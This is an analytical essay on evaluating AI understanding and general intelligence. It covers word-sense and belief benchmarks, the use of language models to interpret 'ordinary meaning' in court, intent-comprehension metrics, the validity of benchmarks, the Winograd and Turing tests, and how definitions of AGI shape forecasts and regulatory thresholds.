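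One of the published figures is hard to interpret. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* gives the average agreement between people as 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across words, and concludes that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as agree. But if a question has only two answers and a proportion *q* of people choose one of them, two random people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below 0.5. A figure of 33 per cent must therefore measure something else. The grouping of participants and their guesses about each other are better evidence.

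These differences are also more about what people associate with a word than what they apply it to. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin can still point to the same finches. Other studies have found that people also differ in what they apply a word to. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who found in 1973 that people put the boundary between cups and bowls in different places. Such differences do no harm in many conversations, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing a concept.

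### Answer keys that people write

Researchers often test a model's knowledge of word meanings by giving it a sentence and a list of dictionary senses and asking which sense applies. The answer key comes from human annotators, so such a test can't easily show that a model is more precise than people. Suppose a second annotator agrees with the key on 80 sentences out of 100 and a model agrees with it on 88. The model may have a better grasp of the senses than the second annotator, or it may have picked up the first annotator's habits in doubtful cases. If it picked up those habits, a key from someone else would have lowered its score.

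An evaluator could avoid this problem by having 50 people label each sentence, then checking, for each person, whether that person or the model better predicts the other 49 people's labels. This would still test only the divisions between senses that the dictionary's editors drew. *Opposing Effects of Semantic Diversity in Lexical and Semantic Relatedness Decisions* describes the view of some psychologists who doubt that a word's uses divide neatly into a fixed number of senses.

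Models probably have the clearest advantage over most users in defining expert terms, because people rely on experts for words they could not define themselves. Few people could correctly define a strictly dominant strategy, and models usually can. But research on potemkins found that models misapply some concepts they define correctly, so a good definition is not enough to show that a model uses the word precisely.

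### Ordinary meaning in court

Judges have a practical reason to care about usage, because American courts often read an undefined term in a contract or statute as ordinary speakers would. In *Snell*, the contractor James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, in a family's garden. The family sued him after their daughter was injured on it. His insurance policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word.

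Newsom first looked up "landscaping" in dictionaries, which didn't help. Some definitions mentioned only plants, which would exclude paths and lights. Others covered only work done for appearance, which would exclude regrading a garden to keep water out of a basement, as he had once done himself. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Its answer described changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and mentioned paths and fences, which matched his own sense of the word. ChatGPT also answered, when asked, that installing an in-ground trampoline could be landscaping.

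The answer did not affect the ruling. The court ruled against Snell because he had declared in his insurance application that he did not build playground equipment. In a separate opinion, Newsom proposed that judges consider using language models alongside dictionaries. On reflection, he thought it was better to ask the general question about meaning than the one about the trampoline. He also preferred models to surveys of the public, which he considered too slow and expensive for courts.

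In a second case that year, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, he found that the answers varied slightly around a common core, and suggested that a survey of millions of Americans would produce similar variation. The comparison is doubtful, because the variation in a model's answers depends on a setting that the developer or user controls, and there is no reason for it to match the variation between people.

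Purushothama and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the proposal, asking 15 models about each of the 138 disputes in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some added "not", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The verdict stayed the same across all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models gave the same verdict in every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

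This standard is severe, because a single odd answer in nine counts as a failure. One version asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was *not* covered, which would confuse many people. The human participants saw only one version. On average across the nine versions, GPT-4 gave its own majority answer about 82 per cent of the time, which is much more consistent than the headline result suggests. The remaining inconsistency is still a serious weakness in court, where a lawyer could keep rewording the question until she got the answer her client needed.

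The researchers also compared the models with 1,338 Americans, about 30 of whom had judged each dispute. GPT-4 came closest to their judgments. A linear fit to its answers to the plain question explained 60 per cent of the variation in the share of people who thought the policy applied. If one knew where to set the cutoff between its "yes" and "no" probabilities, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

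Deciding whether GPT-4 knew ordinary usage better than an ordinary speaker also requires knowing how often a single speaker agrees with the majority. GPT-4 would predict the majority's view better than a randomly chosen participant if, on average, 75 per cent of participants sided with the majority, but worse if 90 per cent did. An error rate of one in six disputes may be unacceptable in court, as Purushothama and colleagues argue, and may still be lower than the error rate of a judge's own intuition.

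However, GPT-4 did not represent the split between people well, and gave confident answers where they were divided. On the line of best fit, about 82 per cent of people agreed when GPT-4 was certain that a policy applied, and about 30 per cent thought the policy applied when GPT-4 was certain that it did not. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17 per cent of people did, perhaps because paint is not water.

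Fourteen of the 15 models were openly available ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose models with little or no training beyond following instructions. The study is therefore a good test of the argument from exposure, which concerns what models learn from large amounts of text, but weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026. It also doesn't establish why the models failed. Purushothama and colleagues suggest that a model asked about a word's meaning mostly repeats what people have written *about* words, for instance in dictionaries and forums, instead of drawing on how people use them. If so, a model could have learned usage accurately and still answer a judge's question badly.

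Models apply the law less consistently than they define words. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions to three models, repeating each question, and found that the models gave inconsistent answers about which side should win on 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 per cent of them. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, so some of these cases may have been close. The overlap between models partly supports that explanation. All three were inconsistent on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their inconsistencies were unrelated. But the most consistent model gave differing answers on 53 questions, and at least one of the other models was consistent on more than half of those.

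### "Know" and "believe"

The words "know" and "believe" allow a clearer test, because English speakers largely agree that a person can believe something false but can't know it. Suppose a user writes that she believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then asks a model whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, even though the Wall is not visible from there.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, KaBLE, to test such distinctions. The 2025 version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. All the models had trouble acknowledging a false belief that the user expressed in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, and that of DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems before answering, fell from over 90 to 14.4 per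 cent. The newest models in the study were over 90 per cent reliable at judging whether statements were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, so the problem was not ignorance of the facts.

In the 2024 version, models averaged 80.7 per cent on questions about other people's beliefs and 54.4 per cent on questions about the user's own. Both kinds of question use the verb "believe", so misunderstanding it can't explain the difference. The models may instead have treated "I believe" as an invitation to check the claim and correct the user. If so, they failed to recognise what the user was asking, which could be a serious mistake when, for example, a doctor is trying to record what a patient believes about her illness.

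*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), a study from August, is designed to distinguish between such explanations. It replaces "believe" with expressions built on 18 verbs and gives models instructions that require, permit or forbid them to check facts. A model that misunderstands a verb should keep making mistakes when told not to check facts, while a model that is too eager to correct people should improve. According to the study's title, success depends on the phrasing. This is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the distinction between belief and fact, but it does not show that models lack the distinction.

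Suzgun and colleagues also concluded that models lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth. The choice of standard matters here too. Philosophers insist on this requirement, but a football fan whose team has just won may say "I just knew we were going to lose" without being corrected. Marti and colleagues cite research finding that philosophers think of knowledge differently from other people. A model that accepts the fan's remark is wrong by the philosophers' standard but may be following ordinary usage.

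Exposure to text may also not fully explain how people talk and reason about knowledge. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models on stories in which a character may have a false belief. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know, but the statistics of language did not fully account for this sensitivity in people.

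### Measuring whether a model follows what users want

A model that is good at recovering what users want should give the same answer to different wordings of one request and different answers to different requests. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, turn this idea into a score. They take a set of related requests, such as questions about a household's budget, and divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

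*IS* + *AS* + *MU* = 1

Intent sensitivity (*IS*) is the share of variation in a model's answers that comes from differences in what users want. Articulation sensitivity (*AS*) is the share that comes from differences in how they word the same request. Model uncertainty (*MU*) is the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt many times.

Suppose users ask how much to budget for a week's groceries, some for two people and some for four. For two people, a model's answers average $100 with one wording and $140 with another. For four people, they average $200 and $240. The averages for the two requests, $120 and $220, are each $50 from the overall average of $170, which gives a variance of 50², or 2,500. The average for each wording is $20 from the average for its request, which adds 20², or 400. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 2,100, the total is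 5,000. *IS* is then 50 per cent, *AS* 8 per cent and *MU* 42 per cent.

Kunievsky and Evans combine these into an index that is high only when the answers depend strongly on what users want and little on how they word it. They first calculate how much of the explained variation comes from intent,

*MVS* = *IS* / (*IS* + *AS*)

which is 0.86 in the example. The index is then

*ICI* = 2 × *MVS* × *IS* / (*MVS* + *IS*)

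or about 0.63. *MVS* would mislead if used alone. A model with an *IS* of 20 per cent and an *AS* of 2 per cent has a higher *MVS*, 0.91, only because its answers hardly respond to the prompt at all. Its index is 0.33.

They used GPT-4.1 to write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different details, such as a different income, and each version had 10 wordings. They produced the wordings by translating a prompt through a series of unrelated languages and back into English, then used GPT-4.1 to discard wordings whose meaning had changed. Human raters found that the remaining wordings largely kept their meaning. Five models then answered each prompt 25 times.

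Differences in what users wanted accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in answers for the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50 per cent for the other three, which had 12 to 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did only slightly better on the index than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The larger models also responded more to wording. All five models came from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Kunievsky and Evans leave newer reasoning models to future work, so the study establishes a method more than it describes the models people use in 2026.

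A model can have a high index and still misunderstand its users, because the measure rewards consistency. A model that always took "bimonthly" to mean twice a month could get an excellent score while misreading 55 of the 100 users. Kunievsky and Evans accept this and recommend using their measure together with tests of accuracy. They give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020 that answers questions about 2023 with outdated figures. If it does so consistently, they count it as following the user's intent.

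The formal definition excludes the calendar problem because it assigns one intent to each prompt. Two users who type "set up bimonthly meetings" and want different things count as having the same intent, so the measure can't detect that the model has given one of them the wrong schedule. To test for that, an evaluator would have to ask the users privately what they meant, give the model the same words and the context a colleague would have, and compare how often the model and the colleague schedule the right number of meetings.

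## Why criteria are hard to agree on

Every test depends on a definition. Kunievsky and Evans's measure, for example, depends on how they define a user's intent. Many published tests have a disputed definition or none. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
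|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Only 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition, and the experts judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. About 37 per cent of all benchmarks therefore have a contested definition, 41 per cent have an accepted one and 22 per cent have none. One contested concept is "harmlessness", which has many possible definitions but none that most researchers accept.

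The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Forty-six of the papers had two reviews, and agreement between them, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that means two reviewers give the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore somewhat uncertain. They also leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

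The lack of statistical tests makes it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. Suppose two models take separate samples of 500 questions, and one gets 73 per cent right and the other 70 per cent. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define what they are measuring, measure only that, choose questions that represent the whole task, and state the limitations of any material they reuse. They should also check whether models have trained on the questions, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. If nobody agrees on a definition, developers can at least say what the property is not, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

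They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Developers who followed all eight recommendations would make it obvious when two benchmarks measure different things under one name, but people could still disagree about which one measures reasoning.

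### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI systems deserve more credit often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, by accepting a test and then saying it didn't matter once a system passes it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The accusation is sometimes fair, but a system passing a test doesn't show that the test was a good one.

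Some of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge rejected it after systems had passed. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to and has two versions. The versions differ by a word that changes the answer, so a crude rule such as choosing the nearer noun is right exactly half the time.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance at a competition in 2016, but that accuracy on a standard set of 273 sentences rose from 72.5 per cent in May 2019 to 90.1 per cent that November. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of Levesque's early collaborators, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

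Critics had raised this objection years before any system succeeded, though it looks like moving the goalposts because the test's designers had thought that any score reliably above 50 per cent would be a significant step towards understanding. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was building the test, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, later developed the first system to do much better than chance.

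The designers could also appeal to their own published rules, since rejecting a score because the test broke those rules is not changing the criteria after the fact. One rule was that simple word associations should not give away the answer, which excluded a pair of sentences about a racecar going "fast". The item about repairing a roof breaks that rule, and RoBERTa's success on nonsense versions of the sentences suggests that other items do too.

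Kocijan and colleagues are less convincing when they doubt that any benchmark made of many small examples of one task could test common sense. A sceptic could use that doubt to dismiss each new success. They partly avoid this problem by suggesting harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots now do both every day. A sceptic who held this view in 2022 should therefore either give the systems some credit or explain what is wrong with these tests too.

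An objection is special pleading if the person making it can't name any result that would change her mind, or if she would drop the objection if a person had the same score. But treating people and models differently can be fair. School exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an evaluator may have good reason to trust a child's score and doubt a model's. She needs evidence that the model reaches its answers differently, such as RoBERTa's results on the nonsense sentences.

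Rejecting a test doesn't show that a system lacks the ability the test was meant to measure, though sceptics sometimes suppose it does. If the Winograd sentences don't measure common sense, a high score on them is no evidence either way about whether a system has it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, points out that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

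### The Turing test, passed and failed

Researchers have reported both that language models pass the Turing test and that they fail it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 21 per cent.

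If a program imitated people perfectly, participants could not tell it from a person and would choose it as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 much more often, so they must have noticed some difference and taken it as a sign of being human. A score above 50 per cent therefore partly measures what participants expect people to sound like.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, call such claims of success premature. They argue that no earlier study had followed Turing's instructions precisely, and they ran a test that followed them as closely as they could. Only one participant mistook the model for a person. The two results don't contradict each other, because the rules were different and the model seems to have been GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5. Finding out how much the rules matter would require testing one model under both sets.

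*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, this time in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges identified the model correctly in 17, incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in 3. Subtracting wrong identifications from right ones and dividing by 36 gives a ratio of 0.03, where chance would give 0. The model met the researchers' preregistered criterion, but with so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges who always made a choice would be right 68 per cent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a model that people can't detect or one they detect fairly often.

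Temtsin and colleagues object because they want to keep Turing's original criterion, not change it. Their experiment is therefore a better test of Turing's question, but not necessarily better evidence of thinking, because Turing accepted that a machine might think and still lose the game.

### Criteria stated in advance

Jones and Bergen also registered their plans in advance. This is an easy way to avoid one kind of dispute, because it stops researchers from changing the pass mark after seeing the results. But it doesn't show that passing means what people say it means. Levesque and his colleagues had also published their criterion in advance, and several people who had helped develop the test later rejected it.

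In 2012, after a talk on the Winograd challenge, Craig Boutilier asked its designers whether a system's success would, by itself, convince them that it was intelligent. Evaluators could answer that question in writing before they run a test. For example, one might write, "If the model gets at least 95 per cent of these 500 questions right, and no more than 55 per cent of the nonsense versions, I will conclude that it can use everyday knowledge to interpret pronouns." A critic could still show that the questions had leaked or that the sample was too small, but she would be disputing whether the conditions held. The evaluator could not later claim that the model had common sense in general.

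Even a written criterion needs someone to interpret it. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, writes detailed rules for deciding whether each event has happened. An early version of one question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a system to "reliably pass" a Turing test of a certain type. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on whether a system qualifies. Another author and other experts could reach a different verdict under the same rules.

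### Definitions of general intelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they include, which people they compare a system with, and how they combine the results. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th.

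*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table of example AI systems, classified by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The table lists AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a virtuoso at a narrow task, and ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning at least equal to an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. By this scale, a form of AGI already existed in 2023, although "competent AGI" did not.

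A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a different comparison group. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. It proposes testing systems on private, independently checked tasks and comparing their results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice of group can reverse a verdict. Most adults in Britain can't translate Finnish, so a poor translation program would beat their median but fall far below the median of people who can.

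Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This understates how demanding the standard is. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but still well below half. Most people would therefore fail this standard if an evaluator used it as the criterion for general intelligence.

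*A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts tests from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human abilities are related, and gives a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 did not pass, doing well on knowledge but showing serious weaknesses elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

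How close a system seems to AGI also depends on how an evaluator combines the scores, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows by varying an exponent *p*. With *n* abilities and scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the general formula is

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and the lower *p* is, the more a single weakness reduces the total. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 10 per cent on memory. Its total is 91 per cent when *p* is 1, about 79 per cent as *p* approaches 0, and about 53 per cent when *p* is −1. All three totals are below 100 per cent, so the system is not AGI by any of them, but how close it appears to be depends on the choice of *p*.

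Forecasters have used other definitions. Metaculus now asks about a "weakly general" system and a "general" one. The early version of the weaker question requires a system to pass the Turing test, score 90 per cent on Winograd sentences or a similar test, score well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to the copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki, the stronger question requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert questioning is meant to expose it. A comment on Mantic's *In what year will we have AGI* lists the other requirements as assembling a model car and scoring highly on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of programming.

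*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a definition based on work. The institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| System | Main requirement | Who decides | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Pass four tests, including Winograd sentences | Question's author and two experts, if people disagree | September 2027 |
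| Metaculus, general | Pass four harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus staff judge whether the Turing test was well designed | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | A majority of its panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

These criteria differ in what they require, not just in how difficult they are. A system could do the work of every lawyer and programmer and still fail Metaculus's stronger test because it couldn't build a model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, points out that a system could also pass that test and be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a product that customers can buy at a reasonable price. Morris and colleagues exclude such conditions because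 one of their principles, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to focus on "Potential, not Deployment".

### How far definitions explain the forecasts

The earliest and latest dates in the table are 23 years apart. The forecasts from the two Metaculus questions are only about three years apart. This smaller gap is the best indication of how much the definition alone changes the forecast, because about the same number of people answered each question on the same website, and many probably answered both.

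A more demanding definition could have a larger effect. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a model to succeed on 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, twenty years before the panel's median date for AGI. These experts apparently expect rapid progress in software but a long wait before AI can do nearly every kind of office work cheaply.

But the forecasts also differ in other ways. Assuming that AGI comes before 2100, which they considered 80 per cent likely, the experts gave it a 50 per cent chance of coming by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove that assumption gives 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. If one treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, the chance therefore reaches 50 per cent around 2057. Removing the assumption widens the gap by about seven years, even though the definition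 stays the same.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them, even when the definition is the same. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2048. Metaculus users now expect it by 2030. Part of the difference comes from four years of progress, and part may come from Metaculus's forecasters, who seem unusually interested in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less.

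New evidence can also change forecasts within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. The forecaster who expected the fastest progress had previously given an even chance of this before 2029. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027.

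Small changes in wording may have the largest effect. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047, but did not expect full automation of all occupations to be possible until 2116. It attributes this 69-year gap entirely to the choice of definition, which is doubtful because occupations consist largely of tasks, and a machine that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. The researchers' answers probably depended heavily on how the question was worded.

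We can therefore attribute only the three-year gap on Metaculus, out of the full 23 years, to definitions with any confidence. The surveys differed in definition, forecasters and date, so the rest could come mostly from definitions or mostly from other causes. Asking the same people about all three definitions in the same week would separate the effect of the definitions from the other causes.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

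Regulators have to decide now which models to regulate, while forecasters can wait to see how a question turns out. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard is designed to rise as the best models improve.

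Bean and colleagues note that the Act calls for assessing risk with suitable benchmarks, and their review gives reason to doubt that such benchmarks exist for every relevant capability. The Act also has a simpler rule, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, without defining a capability. But it measures only the computation used in training, and a more efficient developer could reach the same capabilities with less. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, and lets the European Commission add models below the threshold.

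AI companies set their own thresholds, usually in words instead of numbers. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI used "Critical" for capabilities that could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. No test score corresponds directly to that description. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

A company must also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose its threshold is that 20 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help. In a trial, 6 out of 50 succeed, which is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 24 per cent. The company will not act if its rule is to add safeguards only once it has shown that the model is over the threshold, but it will if its rule is to add them unless it can show that the model is below it. In May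 2025, Anthropic took the more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had.

Two companies could therefore use the same definition and test, get the same result, and still treat the same model differently. They also have an interest in the outcome, since stricter safeguards cost money and can delay a release. Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent party audit both the tasks and the results, which would be at least as useful here as it is for AGI.

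### What to do with a disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a disagreement is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether people still disagree. Banning the word "pass" leaves little disagreement about the Turing test. People can agree that participants took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, and that only one participant made that mistake about a model in a game that followed Turing's instructions more closely.

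The same method clears up much of the dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who already agree on the facts about LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If they stopped using the word "understands", they could still disagree about which property a scientist should care about. More testing would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about values.

In most published evaluations, it is best to leave out the disputed word and state the separate claims. The sentences get longer, but readers can see exactly what the evidence supports. This doesn't work everywhere, though. If an insurance policy uses the word "landscaping", a court has to decide what the word covers, and a patient deciding whether to trust a medical chatbot may have little use for a list of nine scores.

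Another option is to let a word have several senses. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the many meanings of AGI are not a problem in themselves, because many important concepts resist precise definition. In its view, the difficulty of turning a meaning into something measurable holds back progress. Metaculus has separated two senses of the term. Its question about the first "Artificial General Intelligence" is now about the first "weakly general" system, and another question covers the stronger sense.

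Defining separate senses of "AGI" helps only as long as people say which one they mean. If a system met Metaculus's weaker criteria, some news outlets would probably report that AGI had arrived, and many readers would take this to mean a system that could do their jobs. The term "Emerging AGI" carries the same risk, since a company could drop the word "Emerging".

People can also fix one meaning by convention. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. This was possible because the Union had the authority to decide and little money depended on the result. No body has that authority over the term "AGI", and much more depends on its definition. Temtsin and colleagues note that passing the Turing test serves as a marker for AGI in commercial and legal settings, and DeepMind builds some of the systems that its own definitions would rate.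 A fixed test would also give developers a reason to train for it, as they did with the Winograd sentences.

It is easier to agree on what researchers must report than on the criteria themselves. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to expect a paper to name its constructs, explain how each metric relates to them and discuss whether the metric is valid. It adds that a popular benchmark is not necessarily a suitable one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly says that definitions of AGI should state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. Two researchers could follow all this advice and still disagree about what understanding is, but each could tell from the other's paper which results would have counted as failure.
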